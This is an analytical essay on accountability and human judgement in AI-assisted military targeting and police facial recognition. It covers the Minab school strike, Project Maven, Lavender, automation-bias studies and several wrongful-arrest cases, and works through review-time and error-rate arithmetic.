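Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, and Albergotti's mostly answer different questions, though they seem to contradict each other. Albergotti's sources explain where the mistake came from, while Bloomberg's explain why nobody corrected it before the strike. A human error such as an outdated label can seem more authoritative when a modern system presents it as a recommendation. Albergotti's own article quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, on the risk of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs".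 Bloomberg's sources were probably closer to the evidence, since they took part in the review, but they too are anonymous, and others cannot check what they said.

The main disagreement is over whether Maven made a difference. If planners would have taken the site from the old list anyway, too much trust in the software may have changed nothing. If the faster process removed hours in which someone would have opened the file or looked for a newer image, that lost time may have been decisive. Maven's records could help settle this by showing who viewed the target and for how long, and whether reviewers rejected other recommendations that relied on old data. The Pentagon has not released any such records.

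The third question is whether the strike was lawful. In its report, A/HRC/63/61, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of ...". *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) also quotes the mission's phrase "indiscriminate attacks". Unlike the accounts of the internal inquiry, this is a published finding. But "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission cannot punish anyone. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Neither conclusion depends on whether a person or a program put the school on the day's list.

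### An inquiry without an answer

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. A CNN source said officials knew "within days" how the mistake had happened. By 11 March the preliminary finding was that the United States was responsible, which contradicted what President Trump had been saying. Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation, according to the radio station WFMD.

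The investigator came from outside, but the findings went in April to Central Command, whose conduct they concerned. A US official later told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that the delay since then was because the failures needed further examination, as they went back years and involved "multiple layers of potential missteps". The official also said that the investigation had replaced the usual third phase of assessment. A source told CNN that an additional review by the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have established fault but could have served as evidence.

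In July, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and 24 colleagues in Congress demanded that the Pentagon release a public version of its findings and explain how the school had become a target (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). According to Airwars, the closest the United States had come to an admission by June was a statement that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the Revolutionary Guard base.

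In October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth when the inquiry would be published. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections in November. The Pentagon did not confirm this. Gillibrand called the reported plan "cowardly", according to *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay* (2026). The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, and no release had been reported by early December, a month after the elections. News reports also give no sign that the military has disciplined anyone.

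Under Bovens's definition of accountability, Congress is a forum that has asked questions and received no answer. The senators asked only for an unclassified version of the report, so the Pentagon could respond and still keep parts secret. It may have sound reasons to do so, such as protecting intelligence sources.

Central Command has nevertheless tightened its targeting rules and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This is a sensible response to one of the failures. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person, which might well have identified the school. Such a check would not have helped with the failure that CNN's sources described, because a commander in a hurry can ignore a warning from a program as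 easily as one from an analyst. The commander also has one more reason to approve a target without checking it if the program flags nothing.

### Which ideas fit the case

Minab is a poor example of a responsibility gap. No account suggests that the missiles selected the school autonomously, although a Ukrainian drone developer said in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Königs argued that a gap can arise only if nobody was careless, and the reports describe possible carelessness at several stages.

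The problem of many hands fits much better. Thompson's approach is to judge each person's contribution and excuses separately, and the available reports allow only a first attempt:

| Who | What they reportedly did | What their share of the blame depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst in 2019 | Recorded the changes in an unconnected tool | Whether the analyst knew that the note would go no further |
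| Later reviewers | Left the target record unchanged | Whether they had newer images and time to compare them |
| Managers of the databases | Left them unconnected | Whether they had the money and authority to connect them |
| Officials who cut civilian-harm staff | Weakened a separate check | Whether they knew what would go unchecked |
| Senior commanders | Ignored warnings to avoid delay | How specific the warnings were |
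| Maven's users and the approving officer | Trusted a recommendation | What they could see and how long they had |

The analyst probably deserves little or no blame. The commanders may deserve a great deal, if CNN's sources are right, because they had a warning and the power to wait. The phrase "multiple layers of potential missteps" may be accurate, but it could also make one bad decision look like a small part of a large accident. An inquiry that found only that many people were involved would miss Thompson's point that each of them can still be judged.

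So far nobody has become a moral crumple zone, because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anyone. The humans blamed in Albergotti's headline are thousands of people rather than a single operator. The risk will come when the inquiry's findings are published. The statement that a human made the final decision may be true, but it draws attention to an officer who may have known less about the site than the analyst did in 2019. Amnesty International USA accused Anthropic's chief executive of shifting blame in this way to an unnamed "human" in the military.

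Agency laundering describes this case only in part. The Pentagon has not claimed that Maven was responsible, and Central Command has insisted that humans make the decisions. Hegseth has put off questions by referring to the investigation, which delays an account but does not disguise who made the decision. The critics who rushed to blame AI in the first days came closest to giving the Pentagon an excuse, because a story about a rogue algorithm would have drawn attention away from the databases, the staff cuts and the commanders.

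Officers inside Central Command may have laundered responsibility if they treated Maven's recommendation as sufficient reason to strike and expected others to do the same. But they may have had no time to do anything else. If each had only minutes to deal with a long list of targets, much of the responsibility lies with whoever set that pace.

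## How speed and volume reduce human judgement

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the war, according to a White House count that Klare reports. That is about 342 a day. A person presumably approved each strike, but approval can mean spending an hour with the file or glancing at a label. An officer who only glances at the label makes the formal decision but exercises little judgement. Judgement can be reduced in this way by three routes.

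Time pressure means reviewers have too many cases to check properly. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to stop checking, when one's own evidence contradicts it, and it can affect even reviewers who have enough time. Framing means the software determines which cases and facts reviewers see, so even a careful sceptic can judge only those. Hiring more reviewers would relieve time pressure but would do little about framing.

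### Minutes per case

The average time available for a human check is easy to work out:

review minutes per case = reviewers × hours × 60 ÷ cases

The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets in Iran, so these staffing figures are invented. Ten reviewers each working a twelve-hour day would have 7,200 minutes in total, or about 21 minutes for each of 342 targets. Five reviewers with 684 targets would have about 5 minutes for each.

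The true average could be lower, because reviewers also spend time on targets they reject, and two people checking the same target use twice as much time. If the first day's list had about 1,000 targets, the figure The Decoder gave, ten reviewers would have had 7 minutes for each. But planners had compiled many of the targets long before the war, so the last check did not have to establish everything.

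Cases also differ in how much time they need. Five minutes may be plenty for a radar station that a drone filmed that morning, but far too little for a building whose label is ten years old. Reviewers need time to find out which kind of case they have before they can decide how long to spend on it.

Software adds targets to a list faster than an army can add people to review them. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, the Maven Smart System supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Klare describes how commanders can have the system list targets of a given type, such as missile batteries or senior officers, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

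Time pressure can also arise without this technology. In April 2018, an American drone strike near El Buur, in Somalia, killed a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023) quotes a military review, which found that analysts were "under perceived pressure" to act as quickly as possible and disagreed about who was in the vehicle. Yet the Pentagon's investigation concluded that the unit had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). An inquiry that looks only for breaches of procedure will not fault haste if the procedures allow it.

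### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known claim about review time concerns Lavender, a system that Israel has used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender rated people by how likely they were to be militants and had marked up to 37,000 of them as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the sources, officers mainly checked that the target was a man. The sources also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time.

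At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour days. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 names would be wrong, and checking the target's sex would catch only the women among them.

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the account of decisions made in seconds was "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

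Outsiders cannot settle this because the officers are anonymous and the army has not published logs of how long each review took. But the explanation Kahn and colleagues prefer still leaves little judgement to the person at the screen. If commanders set the system's confidence threshold in advance, they largely determined how many innocent people would end up on the list. An investigator would then learn more by questioning those commanders than by timing the officers' reviews.

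### Do people follow the machine?

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants carried out a simulated drone mission after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, but not that its advice was random.

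The 135 participants in the laboratory changed their answers 58 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72 per cent of all rounds, but their final answers were right in only 54 per cent of rounds where the robot disagreed. In an online version with 423 people, participants changed their answers in 67 per cent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference, as people changed their answers 65 per cent of the time even when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

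These results are striking, but the task was unusual. Participants tried to recall something they had barely seen, could not check it, and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. They rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, and those who deferred to the robot had been less sure than those who did not. Holbrook and colleagues accept that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. The study also had no human adviser for comparison, so the results could reflect a willingness to trust anyone who sounds competent.

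Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, described as either well tested or still in testing, and could revise their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance was most common among those who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew more.

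In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the civilians. They did so in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a machine or a person. The civilians paid almost no attention to how well tested the adviser was. In the easier rounds, where they could see enough to check the AI's advice, they switched to a wrong answer because of it 9 per cent of the time.

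This is encouraging for armies. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain it, though they say they cannot prove this. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, who were doing barely better than guessing and so had good reason to take advice. The experiment also does not show how the cadets would behave after ten hours on shift in a real war.

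Two Dutch studies from 2023 found that people were selective about the advice they took. For one of them, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The participants in the third were all civil servants. None of the groups followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more likely to accept advice that matched a stereotype about a social group, whether from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had made them wary.

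For *'Just like I thought'*, Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested a mock predictive policing system on 124 Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own judgement, and adding an explanation did not increase their trust. This suggests that experienced officers can resist bad advice. It also means that a fair system may fail to correct prejudiced officers, who will ignore recommendations that contradict their view and cite the rest as support.

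People also say they are sceptical of advice from machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 study of military ethical dilemmas, several participants advised by a robot wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none described following the advice blindly. But people may not notice how much advice has influenced them, so these statements are weaker evidence than a count of changed answers.

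Across the experiments, people deferred to computers mostly when they were unsure and could not check the answer, rather than automatically. A long list of targets with a few minutes for each creates those conditions, so time pressure can make automation bias worse.

High accuracy can also make the problem worse. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If software is wrong once in 200 cases, a reviewer who handles 25 cases a day will encounter an error about every eight working days, and may have stopped checking for errors by then.

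Ignoring a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### What reaches the screen

In all the target-identification experiments, people gave their own answer before they received any advice. An officer working through a list of recommended targets has no such first answer, because the officer is looking at each site only because the software recommended it. The officer can remove a wrong target but may have no way of noticing a fact that the software left out, such as the fence at Minab.

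A strike in Syria shows that framing can matter even when the software makes no error. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026) that draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that most of the surveillance was directed at the compound. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

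A passenger named Barakat, who lost his right arm, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never published the results of a second review.

The detector correctly detected a vehicle but could not show who was inside, and public accounts do not include what else the commander knew. If the vehicle had been carrying fighters, the detection could have saved the raiding party. But it also meant that the commander had to decide quickly about people no one had been watching, who already looked like a threat because they appeared on the screen near a raid.

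Maven also affects which facts people compare. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems and now need only one, according to Klare. This saves time and reduces the chance of overlooking something. But if two of the old systems gave conflicting information about a building, the discrepancy was a warning, and a single combined picture may hide it.

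### Maven in Somalia

Shabibi's investigation, published in November 2026, also asked what happened to civilians after Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the study's main figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
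| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the increase in the number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain, because there were so few strikes in the earlier period that a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

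The totals also depend on which reports Airwars counts. In 2020, it counted only better-supported cases and put the minimum number of civilians killed in Somalia since 2007 at 71, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The US military had acknowledged only two civilian deaths there by then. The new minimums come to 104 for just four years, so they must draw on later evidence or a wider set of reports.

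The main difficulty with blaming Maven is that the rules for strikes changed nine months before it arrived. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Donald Bolduc, the general who then led American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that the change led to strikes that would not have happened before.

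The strike counts support the same conclusion. The US carried out 14 strikes in Somalia in 2016, or just over one a month. Long War Journal's *US launches 3 more strikes in Somalia* (2017) reports that the total for 2017 had reached 26 by 12 November. Only one of the Somalia strikes that AFRICOM, the US military command for Africa, announced that year took place before June. If nearly all of the 26 came after the March order, the rate had risen to about three a month before Maven was in use. It then rose to about four a month in 2018 and five in 2019. Most of the increase therefore preceded the software. Airwars' "before" period also includes the busy months between the March order and the use of Maven, so it does not compare the old rules with the new.

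The new rules could also explain the higher toll per strike, since they allowed attacks with a greater risk to civilians. They sped up decisions too, without AI. Garowe Online's *Somalia* reports that commanders no longer needed high-level vetting for strikes in these areas, and quotes AFRICOM's commander saying this let his forces attack "in a more rapid fashion". In the formula for review time, the order reduced the number of reviewers and increased the number of cases.

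Maven may still have contributed to the increase, since the rate continued to rise after its arrival and one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. The early software was also not very accurate. According to Bot Mutiny, Manson's book puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained the first models on drone footage from there. Later versions were more accurate. In 2024 Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers in an American corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, though the software did much worse in snow.

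The Pentagon's decision to try such immature software in Somalia raises a question about accountability as well as technology. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Mistakes there also carried less operational risk, according to Manson, though presumably no less risk to Somali civilians.

Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made strikes more accurate. The study cannot show that Maven increased harm either, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures would look much the same if Maven had increased harm, had no effect, or slightly offset a rise caused by the new rules.

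### Where the saved time goes

The first argument for machine assistance is that it saves time people now waste. Suppose a reviewer with 21 minutes spends 15 of them finding recent images and old reports. Software that gathers these in one minute would leave 20 minutes for judgement instead of 6. It could also check the last target of the day as thoroughly as the first. Speed can also save lives when it lets a commander destroy a missile launcher before it fires. Admiral Cooper said that AI tools helped leaders in Iran make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

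There is good evidence that targeting software saves labour. In the exercises Probasco studied, about 20 people using it matched a cell of more than 2,000. But if the two groups handled similar numbers of targets over similar hours, each target received about a hundredth of the staff time. Much of the time saved was probably drudgery, but some of it may have been time in which a person would have noticed that something was wrong.

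There is much less evidence that AI reduces civilian harm. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no figures. The Vincennes case shows that a machine can be right when a frightened crew is wrong, but one case cannot show how often this happens. The West Point results suggest that trained officers might make good use of well-tested advice, but the exercise took place in a classroom.

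Better evidence would come from comparing similar strikes under the same rules, with and without the software, and counting the civilians killed in each. It would also have to include the total number of strikes. In Somalia, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent after December 2017 to keep the minimum death toll at 25.

Some of the saved time could go back into checking. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set period before they see a machine's advice, or showing the advice only if they ask for it. In an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals, such measures reduced people's over-reliance on AI. Requiring five minutes of thought for each of 342 targets would take 28.5 hours of staff time a day, nearly a quarter of the ten imaginary reviewers' total. A commander would have to accept a shorter list or find more staff.

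## How a possible face match becomes an arrest

Police who arrest the wrong person after a face search have usually had far more time than an officer approving air strikes. In October 2018, a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Fifteen months later, police arrested Robert Williams for the theft outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Williams had been driving home from work during the theft. His was the first wrongful arrest in the United States that journalists traced to a face search, and his lawsuit revealed details of most of the steps that led to it.

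### A poor picture and a long list

The shop's video, shot in poor light, showed a heavily built man in a baseball cap who never looked straight at the camera. Five months after the theft, an examiner at the Michigan State Police used a still from the video to search about 49 million photographs, including driving licences and arrest photographs. An expired licence photograph of Williams came ninth on the candidate list. His current licence photograph was in the same database but was not on the list. This should have been a warning, since a still good enough to identify Williams would probably have matched both photographs.

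The examiner could have refused to search with such a bad picture. But a search takes almost no effort, refusing means giving up a possible lead, and someone else would make the arrest.

A place on a candidate list proves very little. In the earlier example, a search of one million photographs returned about ten innocent people. Suppose there is an even chance that the culprit is in the database, and that the software always finds a culprit who is there. If the culprit is in the database, the list has about 11 faces, including the culprit's; otherwise, everyone on it is innocent. The chance that a given candidate is the culprit is therefore ½ × 1/11, or about 5 per cent.

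This figure is an average for the whole list. The face with the highest score is more likely to be the culprit's than the one with the lowest, and the best current software makes far fewer false matches when both photographs are good. But in 2020 James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, gave a similar figure while arguing that officers had to investigate further. He guessed that the technology, used by itself, would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time.

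A candidate can still be a useful lead. In a Cleveland murder case described in the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, police testified that a face search had produced "multiple photos of multiple people". They focused on one, a man named Tolbert, and charged him after finding evidence in his house. The trial judge ruled the search warrant invalid and excluded that evidence, but an appeals court reversed the decision in September 2025.

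### The people who check the list

Human review is supposed to remove the innocent candidates. The best-known test is *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), by David White and colleagues, which used candidate lists from a system that screens Australian passport applications for fraud. Participants had to decide whether the person in a photograph also appeared in a short list of similar faces that the software had selected. Students made errors in more than half the cases with adult faces and more than 60 per cent of those with children's faces.

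Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than the students, so practice alone doesn't seem to help. Specialist examiners with long training did about 20 percentage points better but were still wrong in roughly three cases out of ten. Passport photographs are also much clearer than most stills from shop cameras. But a detective can spend longer on a case than participants in an experiment, and can look for evidence other than the face.

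The task is hard partly because the software has removed the easy cases. Most people can tell two randomly chosen strangers apart, but a candidate list consists of the strangers who look most like the person in the photograph.

Reviewers also know what the software has concluded. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw a label saying that a computer or a person had already judged the two faces to be the same or different. The label changed how similar two faces had to look before they were called a match, but it did not make volunteers worse at telling similar pairs from dissimilar ones. Labels had the same effect whether they came from a computer or a person.

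Combining human and software ratings can make face matching more accurate if the ratings are independent. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues (2018) found that averaging the ratings of one trained examiner and the best algorithm gave more accurate results than combining two examiners' ratings. Police reviewers, however, normally see the software's suggested matches before forming their own view.

In Detroit, the examiner selected Williams and sent the police a report. The report stated prominently that the match was not a positive identification or grounds for an arrest. The examiner could reasonably expect a detective to investigate further before making an arrest.

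### A line-up of lookalikes

The detective put Williams's licence photograph in a line-up with pictures of five other men and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. The contractor, who had seen the thief only in the video, picked Williams.

The contractor's identification mostly repeated the search, although it looked like independent confirmation. The software had looked for faces that resembled the one in the video, and the contractor then chose the face that resembled it most. Even an eyewitness can pick the wrong person, because an innocent person whom the software has selected for resembling the culprit will tend to stand out in a line-up. In a brief for another Detroit case, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) argued that an identification based solely on a face search is "inherently suggestive".

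Such a line-up may add little evidence, as in this example with invented figures. On the list above, the odds that a given candidate is the culprit are 1 to 21. Suppose a witness always picks the culprit but also picks an innocent lookalike half the time. If the witness picks the candidate, the odds double to 2 to 21, a probability of about 9 per cent. Now suppose police instead check whether the candidate's phone was near the shop. If the culprit's phone was certainly there, but only one innocent candidate in 100 had a phone there, finding that the candidate's phone was there would multiply the odds by 100. They would then be 100 to 21, a probability of about 83 per cent.

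The detective could have run a check like this, or asked Williams where he had been. Williams later found a video he had posted from his car at about the time of the theft. But the detective already had a computer match and a witness, which was enough to ask for a warrant.

Other police forces took similar shortcuts. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that 15 of the 23 departments with sufficiently detailed records had arrested people after a face match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, Guariglia (2025) takes this as further reason for a ban. It is also a reason to enforce the departments' existing rules, which most of these arrests broke.

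### What the judge is told

A prosecutor and a magistrate could still have stopped the arrest by asking how the witness knew the thief's face, but they depended on what the detective chose to tell them. When detectives showed Williams the still, he held it beside his own face, and one of them said the computer must have got it wrong. This was only partly true, because the software had ranked eight other photographs above his. Prosecutors dropped the case, and Detroit paid him $300,000 in 2024.

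A more recent case from Florida shows how much an officer can leave out of a warrant application. In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. The main evidence against him was a face match with a similarity score of 93 per cent. Someone who does not know what the score measures could easily mistake it for a 93 per cent chance that the police had the right man.

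In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon's lawyers allege that the officer who swore the affidavit left out several facts that would have changed the decision:

- The image used for the search was poor.
- A search of number-plate records indicated that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around the day of the incident.
- The suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, although Dillon lived hundreds of miles away.
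- Dillon had firmly denied being there.
- He had distinctive physical features that the suspect lacked.

Torpey (2026) reports in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* that a proposed new version of the complaint, filed on 30 November, adds an allegation that face searches also gave contradictory results. A plate search with no hits doesn't prove that a car was elsewhere, because it may not have passed a camera. But a judge who knew about both results could have asked for more evidence. The court has yet to test these allegations at trial.

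Dillon's case also involved several organizations. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office uses a search system run by the sheriff of another county, Pinellas, with algorithms from the company Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The police department in Jacksonville Beach is a separate agency. Each organization can say it supplied only part of what led to the arrest, but the officer who swears an affidavit is responsible for its contents.

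Two other men have had similar experiences in Jacksonville. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports that police wrongly arrested "Nick", a 38-year-old, in a child-sex sting. The case cost him $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter. Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops*, found that the deputy responsible is not on a list of unreliable police officers. A North Carolina man spent more than 50 days in jail over another Jacksonville crime. Prosecutors cited the face match before they dropped his case, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026).

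Angela Lipps was jailed for far longer, 163 days by Vagle's account. On 14 July 2025, officers arrested her at her home in Tennessee, where she was babysitting, for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She was held in Tennessee until October and then in Fargo until 24 December. A judge then dismissed the charges. The facial recognition software had searched billions of photographs from the internet, so even a very low rate of false matches could have produced many lookalikes. Lipps had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and Vagle argues that an investigation before the arrest would easily have found it.

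Extradition gave Lipps little protection. At an extradition hearing, a judge considers whether the prisoner is the person named in the warrant, not whether that person is guilty, and the police had named Lipps. The software's maker said that its results needed independent corroboration. Police in North Dakota admitted "a few errors", including relying on a partner agency's use of AI tools, and changed their policies. According to Vagle, they apologised for the effect on the community's trust but did not apologise to Lipps.

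ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* gives a minimum number of wrongful arrests involving face searches in the United States. The true number is probably higher, since a suspect may never learn that the police used a face search. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count, because police do not publish how many arrests follow from these searches.

Police can fairly reply that older methods also fail. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to most of the American convictions that DNA evidence has overturned. Face searches can also help innocent people. In Florida, Andrew Conlyn faced a vehicular homicide charge after a 2017 car crash, and his lawyers used the search company Clearview AI to find a passer-by who had pulled him out of the passenger seat. The passer-by's account was evidence that did not depend on the match, and prosecutors then dropped the charge.

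### The Kentucky ruling

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled on what an officer must do with a face match before making an arrest. Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. Osorio then sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution, alleging that Kilmer relied solely on a face match, although the department's policy treats matches only as leads.

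Kilmer denied wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that there was "good reason" to think a full account of how Kilmer had identified Osorio would not have produced a warrant.

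The ruling means a detective in Kilmer's position may have to answer personally for an arrest based only on a match, even if a judge signed the warrant. At this stage a court assumes the facts in Osorio's complaint are true, so Kilmer can still dispute them, raise immunity again or win at trial. *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026), from the newsletter Crow's Nest, describes the arrest as "based solely" on a face match, but no court has found this yet. A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, although lawyers elsewhere will cite it.

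The ruling also does not prohibit face searches or settle how much corroboration is enough. This matters in cases like Porcha Woodruff's. Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and she spent 10 hours in jail. The victim had picked her photograph from a line-up after the face search. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that the judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her suit because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest.

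Under the two decisions, an officer who arrests on a match alone may now face a lawsuit, while one who adds a line-up may be safe, even if the witness has only picked out the same lookalike as the software. This gives officers a reason to add a line-up whether or not it tests the match. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the additional evidence would probably have been different if the software had found the wrong person.

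Settlements leave such questions open because they compensate the person arrested without creating a rule for later cases. A Louisiana sheriff's office, for example, agreed to pay $200,000 to Randal Reid, a Georgia man who spent nearly a week in jail after a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

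British police increasingly use live facial recognition, and officers can quickly check the identity of anyone they stop. The share of those stopped who are innocent depends on the size of the crowd, the error rate and how many wanted people walk past. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, the software gives one false alert per 6,000 people, and 18 wanted people trigger correct alerts. There will be about 17 false alerts, so nearly half the alerts will be wrong. If only two wanted people trigger correct alerts, 89 per cent will be wrong, even though the software is just as accurate.

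The rate of one in 6,000 is realistic for some settings. Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured it in 2023 when testing the Metropolitan Police's software at one threshold with a watchlist of 10,000 people. With 1,000 people on the watchlist, the rate fell to one in 60,000. A senior officer who adds names to the list therefore affects how many innocent people officers stop.

Early British results were much worse than the example. At the Champions League final in Cardiff in 2017, South Wales Police received 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were false. The Metropolitan Police's figures for the year to September 2025 are far better:

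| | Worked example | Metropolitan Police |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 100,000 | About 3.1 million |
| Alerts | About 35 | 2,077 |
| False alerts | About 17 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 48% | 0.5% |
| Arrests | – | 962 |

The Metropolitan Police had one false alert for about every 315,000 faces, partly because it uses a higher threshold than the one in the example. Operational figures can't be used to count the wanted people this threshold misses, because nobody knows which of them walked past without an alert. Fewer than half of the alerts led to an arrest. Some correct alerts are for people who are not currently wanted, such as sex offenders whose compliance with court conditions police want to check.

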